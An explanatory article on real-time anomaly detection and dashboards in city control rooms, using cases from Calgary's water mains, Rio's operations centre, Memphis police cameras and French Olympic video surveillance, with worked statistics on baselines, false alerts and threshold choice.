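# Real-time anomaly detection and decision-support dashboards in city government

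## What a city control room and its dashboards do

A city control room is a staffed room where a city government monitors live data about its streets, pipes, weather and public places, and directs its response when something goes wrong. Staff work from dashboards, which are screens that gather the live measures, maps and messages they need to make decisions. Software does much of the monitoring. It compares each new reading with a baseline, the value expected for that place and time based on past data, and treats a reading that differs from the baseline as an anomaly. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, the software sends an alert to the operator, the person at the screen, who assesses it and decides whether to pass it on.

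Cities use these systems for traffic, water supply, flood warning, disease outbreaks, emergency calls and policing. Supporters say early alerts save time and sometimes lives. Critics say cameras installed for one purpose are soon used for others. Others would accept the tools if binding rules governed them. Much of the disagreement is about practical questions: whether alerts lead to useful action, whether operators have time to check them, and whether anyone is held accountable when an alert is wrong, missing or not acted on.

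### From the sensor to the record

The Bearspaw South feeder main in Calgary, Alberta, Canada, is 11 kilometres long and carries roughly 60 per cent of the city's treated water. It ruptured on 5 June 2024 and again on 30 December 2025.

The simplest sensor on a main is a pressure gauge. When a pipe breaks, water escapes and the pressure drops. The gauge sends its readings over a data link to the utility's control system, where software checks them against limits and raises an alert if they fall too far. The city learned of the 2024 rupture in this way, from real-time pressure alerts at its treatment plant, and then put its municipal emergency plan into effect, according to APEGA's *Practice Review of the City of Calgary* (2025). (APEGA is the body that regulates engineers in Alberta.)

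A pressure alert comes only after a pipe has broken, so after the first rupture of its Bearspaw feeder main, Calgary added an acoustic fibre-optic system to get earlier warning. The main is a concrete pipe wrapped in tensioned steel wire, and it fails when enough of the wires snap. The system picks up the sound of a wire breaking, which in principle gives engineers time to dig up a weak section. In December 2025, the main ruptured again without that warning. LiveWire Calgary's *Another ‘catastrophic’ break for Calgary’s Bearspaw feeder main* (2025) quotes Chris Graham, who leads the city's planning for its utility assets, as saying there had been "nothing in the monitoring or in the operation of the pipe" to indicate trouble before the pressure dropped at the control room. The City of Calgary maintains that the acoustic system was working normally at the time. Both statements can be true,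 because the system can't detect a failure that comes without audible snaps, and APEGA had already pointed to pipes of this type that burst elsewhere while under monitoring.

People do most of the work after an alert. An operator who sees the pressure fall has to decide whether a pipe has burst, a pump has tripped or a gauge has failed, and whom to call. By 22:34 on the night of the second break, when the city published City of Calgary's *Major water main break in northwest being investigated* (2025), staff were on site, police and firefighters were diverting traffic, and the city was opening its emergency operations centre, a separate room where senior staff from several departments coordinate a large response. Sue Henry, who heads Calgary's emergency management agency, says in a CP24 (2026) account that its job is to "bring the right people together". The local outlet Seek Your Sounds reported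 that the water crew shut off the supply and found the exact location of the break in the early morning. Meanwhile, engineers rerouted water from the city's smaller treatment plant.

The last stage is record-keeping. Control systems generally log readings, alerts and the operator's responses, with the time of each, and crews report what they found and repaired. After an emergency, these records are the main way outsiders can establish what the city knew and when.

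### What "real time" means

"Real-time" covers very different delays. *Real-time Pipe Burst Localization in Water Distribution Networks Using Change Point Detection* (2024) presents software that located simulated bursts in as little as one second by detecting abrupt changes in pressure readings. Calgary's crew needed until morning to locate an actual burst in a pipe under a road.

"Real time" is best taken to mean that data arrive soon enough to change the response, which depends on the event as much as on the equipment. Camera software works in seconds. Rain gauges are slower, since a rate in millimetres per hour means little until rain has fallen for some minutes. Public health departments that watch hospital visits for signs of an outbreak commonly use daily reports, which are quick enough for an illness that spreads over a week or two, though a daily reading of the pressure in a water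 main would be useless. The term covers only the data, so the time an operator takes to check an alert and a crew takes to arrive is additional.

### Three products with one name

City governments use the word "dashboard" for at least three things, and Memphis, Tennessee, has had all of them.

A public performance page shows residents how the city is doing. In its summary of 2025, the City of Memphis reported that it had shared public safety data openly for 52 straight weeks. The University of Memphis argued for a fuller page of this kind, saying that residents who can explore the data themselves are more likely to regard public agencies as accountable and responsive.

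A managers' indicator screen serves department heads and follows the pace of budgets and hiring. *Memphis, Tennessee, USA*, a profile by What Works Cities, a programme that promotes the use of data in city government, describes performance meetings under a former mayor, Jim Strickland. The human resources department reported monthly on police recruitment and attrition. The animal shelter tracked its adoption rate, which rose from 46 per cent in 2014 to nearly 94 per cent.

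A live operations screen shows an operator on shift what is happening now so that they can respond. It displays camera images, vehicle positions, sensor readings and alerts. From here on, "dashboard" means this live screen, not a public page of city statistics. The distinction matters when a city offers evidence, because a public page showing that crime is falling does not establish that alerts to operators contributed to the fall.

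### Where the control rooms came from

Power companies and railways had control rooms long before city halls did. The city version drew heavily on police management. In 1994 the New York Police Department began holding regular meetings, called CompStat, at which senior officers questioned local commanders about maps and counts of recent crime. The figures were days or weeks old, which was recent enough for managing commanders. In July 2005 the department opened an $11 million real-time crime centre to get records to detectives within minutes. Other police forces built their own centres and added live cameras. Memphis followed in the late 2000s, at an initial cost of $3.5 million. Its centre draws on 2,100 cameras at 650 locations and has a wall of more than 40 monitors, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Memphis Police Department*, an entry in a public database of police technology.

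Rio de Janeiro set up a control centre for the whole city because of storms in April 2010, which killed more than 200 people in the state of Rio and left 15,000 families homeless. The mayor, Eduardo Paes, turned to IBM for a centre that could coordinate the response to future disasters. IBM (2010) gave the opening date as 31 December 2010, which may be why some accounts say 2011, and named Cisco and Samsung among the other partners. The design put floods first, but IBM advertised the system as extensible to any event in the city, from a traffic accident to the crowd leaving a football match.

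Luque-Ayala and Marvin's *The maintenance of urban circulation* gives the best picture of how the room worked, based on interviews and visits in April and May 2014. Each agency kept its own control room and procedures but also sent staff to a shared room. They all met for 15 minutes three times a day to report incidents and their responses. The centre also employed coordinators, several with backgrounds in airports and airlines, who followed each incident and pressed slow agencies to hurry. Operators had more than 800 cameras and about 750,000 reports a day from drivers using the navigation app Waze. A cluster of reports from one spot helped them confirm an incident that no camera covered. A striking amount of the work was people talking to one another, and the head of the city's civil defence told the researchers that nothing replaces direct physical contact.

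Rio's rule for heavy rain left the decision to sound the sirens to people. According to *Resiliência* (2015), rainfall of 40 millimetres an hour or more called for careful monitoring, so that staff could judge whether the sirens were needed. Operators at the centre triggered them on the advice of the city's rain-warning service. There were 165 siren and loudspeaker systems in 103 communities.

The centre has grown a great deal since. During the G20 summit in November 2024, it brought together more than forty agencies and used over 4,000 cameras, according to *Urban resilience in major events*. It also runs a public five-level scale for the state of the city, whose top level means that events have exceeded what the municipal government can handle at once. Its work has also changed. In 2014 Luque-Ayala and Marvin found that policing, which the Brazilian constitution leaves to the state and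 federal governments, was a minor part of it. In January 2026 the city opened new offices for CIVITAS, a surveillance unit that supports police investigations, on almost a whole floor of the same building. The unit has 110 staff and more than 10,000 cameras and radars, according to Prefeitura do Rio's *Prefeitura inaugura nova sede da CIVITAS e triplica capacidade operacional* (2026).

### The Memphis command centre

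Memphis opened a second police control room, the Downtown Command Center, on 24 April 2025. Fleming, in *AI-powered cameras are monitoring Downtown*, likens it to the city's existing real-time crime centre, but focused on one district. It has four monitoring stations in 2,500 square feet, close to the bars of Beale Street and the basketball arena. The Tri-State Defender reported at the opening that retired officers, serving police and security staff from the Downtown Memphis Commission, which promotes the district, run the centre around the clock.

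In Memphis, most of the data come from cameras at road junctions. The city had put up 63 downtown, part of a batch of 228 citywide. Each has four fixed lenses, one for each direction, and a fifth that can turn and zoom. Government Technology's *Memphis Command Center Uses AI to Enhance Emergency Response* reports that the software detects wrong-way drivers, erratic driving and collisions. The fire department receives this information, so crews can choose equipment and plan their approach on the way.

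Officials have described two different uses of the software. In the first, it alerts an operator to a possible crime. The mayor, Paul Young, gave the example of a system that learns to recognise someone breaking a car window. He said it might raise an alert over a person wiping the glass, which an officer would check and dismiss. This assumes that the officer has enough time and a clear enough picture to recognise a false alert. In the second use, an operator searches the camera network for something specific. Police chief C.J. Davis said that officers had searched for a black Jeep and caught suspects in a homicide. Such a search starts from a crime the police already know about, so its success is not evidence that alerts work.

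On the centre's first anniversary, the Memphis Police Department reported that the centre was monitoring more than 300 cameras and had assisted in 143 arrests and given 589 "investigative assists". The department did not say how many alerts operators had received, or how many of the assists began with one. It also reported that downtown crime had fallen by more than 55 per cent since the centre opened. The centre may have contributed, but a before-and-after figure cannot show how much. Downtown crime was already down 26 per cent on the year before when the centre opened, and by the city's own count, serious crime across Memphis in 2025 was the lowest in over 25 years. A federal task force has also been policing the city (Rose, 2026, *Federal task force designed to make Memphis safer faces scrutiny*).

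### Who takes part and who answers

A city control room involves several groups. City departments are responsible for the problem being monitored and usually own the data, as with police and fire in Memphis and the water utility in Calgary. Vendors supply cameras and software, and some, like IBM in Rio, help design the centre. Operators judge the alerts. Elected officials fund the work and are supposed to oversee it. In Memphis, several council members questioned the request for $2.5 million, and one wanted to pause the discussion until they had answers. According to the Memphis Flyer, they asked about the source of the money, a tennis centre project, rather than what the cameras would do. The council approved the request unanimously the same day, before the documents members had asked for were ready. People on the street appear on the screens but are not represented in the room. In Rio they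 also supply data when they report traffic jams.

With so many people involved, it is easy to lose track of who is responsible. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Publishing data does not by itself establish who must explain, to whom, for what, or with what consequences. The University of Memphis argument for a public dashboard was about whether residents see agencies as accountable, but an agency can appear accountable without having to explain its decisions to anyone.

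Calgary's 2024 water main rupture shows what happens when responsibilities are unclear. The Bearspaw South Feedermain Independent Review Panel's *Final Report* (2026) traced the rupture to two decades of postponed decisions. The city had known of the risk since a similar pipe burst in 2004, but it deferred or redirected inspections that staff recommended in 2017, 2020 and 2022. The panel found that no single leader was accountable for the water utility. No official below the city's chief administrator, who had more than 60 other portfolios, had a view of the whole utility. The council received periodic, high-level reports and had little independent expertise to question them. The panel proposed a single accountable executive and an expert oversight board.

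APEGA had reviewed the same rupture eight months earlier and recommended closing its file. It found that the city's engineering practice met its expectations and noted that a Utility Accountability Committee was responsible for overall oversight. APEGA was judging the diligence of engineers and the panel was judging management, so their verdicts conflict less than they seem to. RED FM's *Province to inspect Calgary’s response to repeated Bearspaw feeder main breaks* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the provincial government opened a formal inspection of how Calgary had handled both breaks. Under Alberta law, such an inspection can lead to binding orders to the council, which neither the panel nor APEGA's review could issue.

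## How software decides that a reading is abnormal

A fixed limit was enough for Calgary's pressure alerts because the pressure in a healthy main stays within a known range. Most city measurements vary more. Traffic that is normal at 8 a.m. on a Tuesday would be abnormal at 3 a.m., and a hundred complaints about uncollected rubbish may only reflect a public holiday. For such data, software needs a baseline that changes with place and time.

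### A baseline and a distance from it

An early example is Kansas City, Missouri, which in June 2017 was about to launch a dashboard of anomalies with a software company, Xaqt. It would show staff when, for example, a neighbourhood made unusually many calls to 311, the city's non-emergency number, about missed rubbish collections. In Route Fifty's *Analytics platform helps KC anticipate the needs of its citizens*, Xaqt's founder, Chris Crosby, described the baseline as a "fingerprint" that formed as data came in.

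Crosby gave no formula, but the standard one is short. The software collects past counts for the same place, weekday and hour, and their average becomes the expected value. It also works out their standard deviation, which measures how far such counts typically stray from the average. Then it calculates how far the new reading departs from the baseline, in units of that typical variation:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

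If a neighbourhood usually makes 12 calls about missed collections on a Tuesday, with a standard deviation of 4, a Tuesday with 26 calls has a z of 3.5. Those 14 extra calls would mean little in a district whose Tuesday count often swings by 20, and dividing by the standard deviation accounts for that. It also puts water-gauge readings and call counts on one scale, so the software can use one threshold for both. If ordinary variation follows the bell-shaped normal curve, a reading will exceed a z of 3 by chance about once in 740 checks.

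Newer systems often replace the average with a forecast. *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the usual sequence. Software first splits a series of readings into a trend, a repeating seasonal pattern and a remainder, then forecasts the next value and treats a large forecast error as an anomaly.

Software can also use forecasts to raise alerts earlier. *Scaling Real-Time Traffic Analytics on Edge—Cloud Fabrics for City-Scale Camera Networks* (Sharma, Naman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested on recorded video in Bengaluru, India, that predicts vehicle counts five minutes ahead. Software can then flag a road where the predicted congestion is unusually high, before the jam forms. But cameras covered only about 100 of the 250 or more junctions in the test neighbourhood, and the system inferred the flow on the streets between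 them, so an alert about one of those streets is based on an estimate rather than a direct reading.

Kansas City's chief information officer, Bob Bennett, also said the city could now predict a problem that would be newsworthy in six hours. Comparing readings with a baseline can reveal a problem before reporters find it, but only once the readings have begun to depart from that baseline.

### Small shifts that last

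A threshold on z works badly for a slow leak, which may move a gauge by one standard deviation and keep it there. No single reading looks remarkable, though a whole day of them does. The cumulative-sum rule adds the small departures together:

S(now) = the larger of 0 and S(before) + z − k

The software raises an alert when S passes a limit, h. The allowance k, subtracted at every step, pulls the sum back towards zero while readings are ordinary. With k at 0.5 and h at 5, a lasting shift of one standard deviation adds about 0.5 at each reading, so the sum reaches the limit after roughly ten readings, or 50 minutes for a gauge that reports every five. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025), a paper on cyberattacks against water networks, applies a rule of this kind to the gap between gauge readings and a model's estimates. Its authors adjusted both settings on past data until they had the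 rate of false alerts they wanted. (A false alert is one raised when the event it names has not happened.)

Accumulating evidence can take a long time when a leak grows slowly. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) tested a related approach on a benchmark water network, looking for lasting changes in a 12-hour moving average. In the 2019 data, the method detected all seven sudden leaks within half a day. It detected only four of the nine gradual leaks, and those took 6 to 21 days to detect.

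Some leaks lower water pressure too little for any rule to detect them from pressure readings. In *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated the pressure drop that each of 194 leaks repaired by a Chinese utility would have caused. The median drop was about 2 millimetres of water, against measurement noise of 150 millimetres. Even with a gauge at all 541 junctions of the network and readings averaged over five nights, only 17 of the leaks would have stood out by three standard deviations. Comparing night flows worked better, because the flow into a district rises by exactly the amount that leaks out. This method identified the right district for 85 of the 194 leaks. A city that wants earlier warning of leaks may therefore gain more from flow meters than from better software.

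### Clusters in space and time

Monitoring 15 districts also made false alerts more likely in that study. At a threshold of 3, one district has about a 0.13 per cent chance of a false alert at each check, but the chance that at least one of the 15 has one is about 2 per cent. Mu and colleagues therefore raised the threshold to 3.4. The problem is far larger with disease, because an outbreak may start in any neighbourhood, cover a few streets or half the city, and build over a day or a month. Testing every possible area and period separately would overwhelm a health department with false alerts.

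*A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues, 2005) describes a method for detecting outbreaks that was developed with New York City's health department. The software treats each possible outbreak as a cylinder on a map. The circular base is an area, and the height is a number of days ending with the most recent one. In the New York version, the software tried circles of up to 5 kilometres in radius around 446 points, and periods of one to seven days.

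For each cylinder it needs an expected number of cases. It doesn't use population figures, since nobody knows exactly which residents would go to which hospital. It takes an area's share of all cases in the past month and multiplies that share by the city's total for the day. An area with 2 per cent of the month's cases should have 6 on a day when the whole city has 300. The software then compares the expected number, μ, with the number observed, c, using a likelihood ratio, in which C is the total number of cases in the data:

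ratio = (c / μ)^c × ((C − c) / (C − μ))^(C − c)

The ratio grows as the cases inside the cylinder exceed the number expected, and the same excess raises it more when fewer cases were expected. In a month with 9,000 cases in total, an area with 15 cases where 6 were expected has a ratio of about 115. A larger area with 69 cases where 60 were expected also has an excess of nine, but its ratio is only about 2.

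A search through thousands of overlapping cylinders will turn up some high ratios by chance, so the software tests whether chance could explain a ratio of 115. It keeps the locations of the cases, shuffles their dates at random, repeats the whole search and records the highest ratio. After 999 shuffles, it ranks the real result among the random ones. The probability of a ratio this high arising by chance is p = R / (S + 1), where R is the rank of the real result and S is the number of shuffles, so a result that ranks tenth has a p of 0.01. Because every shuffled set goes through the same search as the real data, the test already accounts for the number of cylinders.

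Health departments usually convert p into the average time between false alerts. With one analysis a day, a p of 0.05 corresponds to one false alert every 20 days for each illness under watch. *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan* (Levin-Rector, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2024), a guide based on New York's practice, recommends alerting only on clusters that chance would produce at most once in 100 days. A department that scanned for 70 diseases at that setting would still expect about five false alerts a week. When a disease is rare, very few cases can be enough to trigger an alert. *Detection of Acute Hepatitis C Outbreaks in California Using SaTScan* reports a three-case cluster that chance would produce about once in 1.7 years, and two of the three cases belonged to a known outbreak.

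The method finds no cluster when an illness rises by the same proportion in every district, because it calculates expected cases from each district's share of the total, and those shares stay the same. A health department also needs a plain citywide baseline to detect such a rise.

### Video software and its list of events

Algorithmic video surveillance software searches live camera images for listed events, mostly without a baseline. France tested it on about 800 cameras around the 2024 Paris Olympics. *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), the evaluation committee's report on the trial, describes in detail how the software worked. A government decree listed eight events: an abandoned object, a weapon, movement against the direction of traffic, entry into a forbidden area, a person on the ground after a fall, a crowd movement, excessive crowding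 and a fire.

Part of the software learns from data. The supplier trains a model on many short video clips, labelled to show which ones contain the object or event, until it can recognise, for example, a person falling or a bag. In France, the software did not adapt to footage from the cameras after this training.

Technicians set rules for each camera by choosing which events to look for, drawing a zone on the picture and entering the settings. Crowding might mean more than ten people in the zone and more than five per square metre. A suitcase might count as abandoned once nobody has stood beside it for a minute. The Paris transport operator, RATP, also set a minimum of 30 seconds between repeated alerts for the same camera, zone and type of event. A longer gap would have prevented some repeats but risked hiding a second event.

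An alert of this kind means that a picture meets a condition someone wrote in advance, however common the scene. Railway maintenance workers trigger the alert for entry into a forbidden area whenever they work on the track. A suitcase triggers the alert for an abandoned object if its owner is standing just outside the picture. The committee accepted that the software had worked correctly in such cases, but the operators had no use for the result. A useful alert has to be correct and call for some action by the city.

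The zone is hard to draw because the picture is flat. A passenger standing safely on a platform can appear to have their head and chest over the track. If someone knocks the camera, the zone no longer covers the right piece of ground, and the software raises false alerts and misses real events. Technicians had set up the Olympic cameras in fine weather, and when heavy rain fell at the start of the Games, operators had to suspend some of them. The committee also found that the software sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects.

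*Lane-Wise Highway Anomaly Detection* (2025) proposes software that learns each lane's normal traffic pattern from roadside cameras and flags departures from it. Such software could catch an event that nobody had thought to include in a predefined list. In a public square, though, it would also flag anyone who behaved in a rare but harmless way, and the operator might struggle to see why. With a predefined list of events, residents can at least find out what the system is set to detect, and a government can remove an item.

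### Why most alerts are false

Real events are rare, and this affects every method described so far. An invented example shows how much.

In a hypothetical city, software checks 1,000 sensors every five minutes, or 288,000 checks a day. On an average day, five real events each raise a single reading by 4.25 standard deviations. All other readings are normally distributed around the baseline. The software raises an alert when a reading's z-score exceeds the threshold.

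With a threshold of 3, the software catches 89 per cent of the events and raises false alerts on 0.13 per cent of ordinary readings. That comes to about 389 false alerts a day, against 4.5 events caught. Precision, the share of alerts that correspond to a real event, is about 1 per cent. Raising the threshold changes the figures as follows.

| Threshold (z) | False alerts a day | Events caught, out of 5 | Precision |
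|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 389 | 4.5 | 1% |
| 3.5 | 67 | 3.9 | 5% |
| 4 | 9 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 93% |

Ordinary readings outnumber events by more than 57,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces false alerts that far outnumber the real events. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, therefore means little unless one knows how common the event was in the test. *Real-Time Lane-Level Crash Detection on Freeways Using Sparse Telematics Data* (2025) reports on software that detects crashes from data sent by moving vehicles. The software caught 62 of 83 crashes and raised only 3 false alerts in 491 cases without a crash, a precision of 95 per cent. Crashes made up about one in seven of the test cases. If they made up one in every 1,000 and the software's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 11 per cent.

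*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that monitors up to 5 million public health data points a day. When the group set alerts using z-scores, with a baseline that moved forward as new data came in, it got tens of thousands of alerts daily. The reviewers gave up on the alerts and went back to looking through charts by hand, guided partly by the news.

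One remedy is to wait for a second reading. If the software in the invented city raised an alert only after two readings in a row above 3, false alerts would drop from 389 a day to about one every two days, and it would still catch four events in five. These figures assume that each event lasts long enough to affect both readings, and that an error in one reading doesn't make an error in the next more likely. The second assumption is often wrong, since a gauge that is faulty now will probably still be faulty in five minutes.

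### Who chooses the threshold

Choosing a threshold is a policy decision, even when a technician makes it, because it means deciding how many false alerts to accept in order to miss fewer events. Statistical analysis can estimate both kinds of error at each threshold, but it can't settle which is more acceptable. In the invented city, lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 catches about 1.5 more events a day and adds 380 false alerts, or roughly 257 for each extra event. If an operator needs two minutes to check an alert, each extra event takes more than eight hours of work. A city might well accept that workload to find people trapped by a flood, but it would be absurd to accept it to find overflowing bins.

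It is easy to make that choice without noticing. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) generally sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of past scores. This is reasonable for comparing methods, because it keeps researchers from picking the threshold that makes their own results look best. In a control room, it would flag one ordinary reading in 20, or 14,400 alerts a day in the invented city.

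Workload is a better guide for setting the threshold. Levin-Rector and colleagues advise health departments to raise it if alerts keep pointing to weak outbreaks that staff lack the resources to act on, and to lower it if the system misses weak clusters that staff could have acted on. The French operators also considered workload when they set some thresholds high. RATP set the speed that counted as a crowd movement so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. The lack of alerts may mean that there were no dangerous movements or that the software missed them.

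The Comité d'évaluation could seldom settle such questions, because counting missed events requires people to watch the same footage and compare notes, and the operators rarely did so. This probably biases the choice of threshold. Operators see every false alert but may never learn of a missed event, so their complaints will tend to push the threshold up. Joshi and colleagues describe reviewers who similarly could not tell whether dull alerts meant a calm day or a badly set threshold. Their group eventually replaced the threshold with a ranked list.

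### What larger models have changed

The main recent development is the time-series foundation model, a large model trained in advance on measurements from many fields. A city might be able to use one on a new sensor without years of local data. But Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normality Constraint Learning* that such a model has learned so many patterns that it can often predict an abnormal reading almost as well as a normal one. The software flags a reading as an anomaly when the prediction error is large, so it can miss an abnormal reading that the model predicts well. To fix this, they leave the large model unchanged and add a small component that steers its output towards a few normal samples from the same series.

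Other results are more favourable to using pre-trained models without further training. In *Zeus* (2026), one such model came first on 42 test datasets, ahead of models trained specifically for the task. However, the researchers searched for the window length that gave each model its best score, which an operator watching live data cannot do.

Benchmark scores in this field also call for caution. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) showed that 316 of the 367 series in a widely used collection from Yahoo could each be solved with a single line of code, so a high score on that collection was weak evidence of progress. The paper set the numbers in each line by trial and error, using the known answers, so the result doesn't prove that one line of code would be enough in a control room.

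Better models could still help a good deal. If a more accurate forecast cut ordinary variation in the invented city by about 30 per cent, the same five events would stand out by 6 standard deviations instead of 4.25. With a threshold of 4.5, the software would catch 4.7 of them on average and raise about one false alert a day. Whether models achieve this on city data depends on how well they cope when the data change. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) identifies the main challenge as telling true anomalies apart from shifts in the data, model errors and harmless fluctuation.

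### Faulty sensors and quiet districts

A broken sensor can cause either kind of error. A gauge that slowly drifts will eventually set off the cumulative-sum rule, though nothing has happened in the pipe. A gauge stuck at a typical value looks normal, so software also has to check for readings that vary too little or stop arriving. Mu and colleagues note that surges in demand, drifting sensors and wrongly set valves can all resemble leaks. In their simulations, software mistook 50 of 250 such disturbances for leaks, but only 1 when it tested these other explanations first.

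Missing data can produce an alert in a place where nothing is wrong. When Kulldorff and colleagues first tried their scan in New York, it found several highly significant clusters that resulted from missing or incomplete hospital records. The formula bases the expected number of cases on the city's total for the day. If one large hospital sends no data, that total falls, lowering the expected number at the other hospitals and making their usual number of patients look like an excess. The researchers removed the affected hospitals or days from the analysis.

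A reading can look abnormal when the sensors are fine but normal life has changed. For example, Joshi and colleagues note that a new policy on how hospitals record admissions can look like an outbreak until someone who knows about the policy explains it. A baseline built on recent data adjusts to such changes quickly, but it also comes to treat a slow leak as normal. A longer baseline avoids that problem but goes out of date. A large past outbreak in the baseline also raises the expected number of cases and can conceal the next outbreak, so Levin-Rector and colleagues advise leaving those days out.

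Software that compares readings with what is usual for a place can also miss service that has always been poor. If a neighbourhood's rubbish goes uncollected every week, a high number of complaints becomes its baseline and doesn't trigger an alert.

Another weakness of complaint data is that they depend on who complains. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu and Bhandaram, 2022) measured this using repeat reports. Once one resident has reported a fallen tree, the city knows it is there, so the rate of further reports shows how readily people in that area report problems. In more than 100,000 reports from New York and 900,000 from Chicago, some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others, even for similar incidents. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) compared 9.6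 million New York reports with about a million government inspections and found that, for the same actual conditions, residents of denser, richer, whiter, older and better-educated areas reported more.

Giving each district its own baseline solves only part of this problem. Suppose two districts have equally bad streets, but residents of one make nine reports a week and residents of the other make three. If conditions in both become twice as bad, reports rise to 18 and 6. For such counts, the standard deviation is typically about the square root of the expected number, so z is 3 in the first district and only 1.7 in the second. A threshold of 2.5 would trigger an alert only in the first. Small places face the same difficulty, which worried the health officials whom Joshi and colleagues consulted because earlier alert methods had penalised small counts.

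Some gaps are easy to fix. A scan based on home addresses would normally leave out patients with no fixed address, so Levin-Rector and colleagues recommend assigning unsheltered patients to a separate, artificial district. Complaints are best checked against inspections that take place whether or not anyone has complained. Balachandar and colleagues found that a model trained on both reports and inspections predicted the actual condition of streets, parks and other services much better than one trained on reports alone. But they had inspection results for only 5 of 139 types of complaint, and New York inspects each street only about once a year. For most kinds of problem, the city has no independent way to tell whether a district has few problems or its residents have stopped reporting them.

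## How an alert becomes a recommendation or an action

An alert shows an operator where to look and little else. Someone still has to work out whether it repeats an alert already on the screen, whether it matters more than the others, what caused it and what the city should do about it. Software can help with each of these steps, and for some city functions it also carries out the response.

### Merging repeated alerts

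Control-room software merges alerts that are close together in place and time so that one event doesn't fill the operator's screen. A burst water main, for example, can set off several pressure gauges, a flow meter and a run of telephone calls, each of which could produce its own alert. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Dashboard Design Guidance For Water Quality Surveillance and Response Systems* (2015) gives a simple example in which software counts residents' complaints about dirty water in each pressure zone (a part of the network supplied at one pressure) and raises a single alert when a zone has too many.

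Merging alerts can also hide an event. Joshi and colleagues, the Carnegie Mellon group whose reviewers gave up on tens of thousands of daily alerts, tried grouping them, usually by indicator, such as cases or hospital admissions. This masked important data because nobody could know in advance which grouping would be most meaningful. They also couldn't merge alerts about cases with alerts about deaths. Deaths follow cases after a delay, so a rise in both on the same day may come from two different events. Merging is safer for pipes because the effects of a break appear nearby and soon, but breaks on two neighbouring streets could still be merged into one incident and the city would send only one crew.

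### A ranked list in place of a threshold

A threshold also produces the same kind of alert for a reading just above it as for one far above it, so the operator has to find out which is which. Joshi and colleagues therefore dropped the threshold. Their software scores each data point by how far it departs from what its own series predicts, based on expectations that users define, and then ranks the series by score. Unlike raw counts, the scores are comparable between a small county and a large state, so an unusual reading in a small place can reach the top of the list.

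This system belongs to Delphi, a research group that gathers public health data from across the United States, rather than to a city. Its users review data and have no crews to send out. But they face the same problem of too many alerts that cities do, and few groups have described their solution in such detail.

Reviewers start from a map of counties, coloured by the past week's scores, and a similar display for the indicators. The ranked list appears below these. Each row opens into a line chart, and the reviewer can add the series for neighbouring areas, for the larger region or for the smaller ones inside it. A coloured strip under the chart shows how the scores changed as hospitals and agencies revised their figures. The reviewer then records the type of event, its severity and whether the software correctly identified its source. After looking at the data, reviewers can also merge several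 events into one finding by hand, as when one noted repeated jumps in respiratory illness across Puerto Rico.

The three-month evaluation involved three reviewers. The researchers registered their measures beforehand and added features one at a time, allowing three to four weeks for each. Reviewers recorded up to 49 events in a session, where they had previously found one or two, and did so 54 times as fast.

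The paper misleadingly presents that figure as a gain over alert-based methods. The 54 compares a ranked list with the manual search that reviewers had gone back to, and the study gives no figure comparing a ranked list with working alerts. A more informative baseline is an earlier version of the system that showed the top-ranked series as plain charts. The full system was five times as fast as that version (six times, in the paper's conclusion), which suggests that the maps, filters and record forms contributed a good deal to the speed.

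The evaluation had other limitations. The developers ran it themselves, two data reviewers sat on the design team, and the systems under comparison ran in different periods, when the number of real events may have differed. A later check matched the reviewers' combined findings to notable public health events, but nobody counted the events that reviewers missed or checked whether any health department acted on the findings.

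A ranked list is less suited to a control room, because it has top entries even on a quiet day and the reader decides where to stop. Delphi's reviewers continue for as long as the entries seem worth their time, which works for a daily review of hospital figures or pothole complaints. But a burst main has to interrupt whoever is on shift. If it were thirtieth on a list, the city would struggle to decide afterwards whether the operator should have read that far. It seems better to use a threshold for the few events that cannot wait and a ranking for the rest.

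### Finding the cause

After picking an alert, the operator looks for its cause. On the dashboards that EPA describes, the operator does this on a map, switching layers on and off to show streets, pipes, hydrants, sensors, complaints and repair work. The colour of a sensor's icon shows its state. In one scheme, red means an alert and yellow means an equipment fault, so the operator doesn't waste time investigating readings from a broken gauge.

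Each type of alert has a written procedure, which the dashboard can turn into an electronic checklist that records the result of every step. The guidance illustrates one procedure with a real utility's dashboard. The operator acknowledges an alert about several complaints of dirty water in the north pressure zone and sees on the map that the complaints form a cluster. The layer of repair work shows an open order to flush a nearby pipe. A monitoring station downstream has recorded two small spikes in turbidity, or cloudiness, too slight for a customer to notice. The laboratory has no samples from that day, and the past year's samples show no seasonal pattern. Because nothing suggests a wider problem, staff follow the normal procedure and take samples at the affected homes.

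The procedure has to fit the type of alert. When the alert is about a cluster of rashes, the operator looks at water readings from up to two weeks earlier, because people fall ill some time after drinking bad water and see a doctor later still. An operator who checked only that day's readings, as they would for a dirty-water alert, could easily miss the cause.

Moving from an alert to the readings behind it is known as drilling down. In *Combining Exploratory Analysis and Automated Analysis for Anomaly Detection in Real-Time*, Shah, Abualhaol and colleagues (2017) distinguish checking that an alert is correct from checking that it is meaningful. Their subject is internet traffic, but the French evaluators met the same distinction when software correctly reported people on a railway track who were maintenance workers. Drilling down can also expose mistakes in the dashboard, and Shah and colleagues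 give the example of a screen that names the network traffic was going to when the analyst needs the one it came from. Replaying a past incident with a known answer reveals such mistakes. A water utility could do the same with last year's burst pipe.

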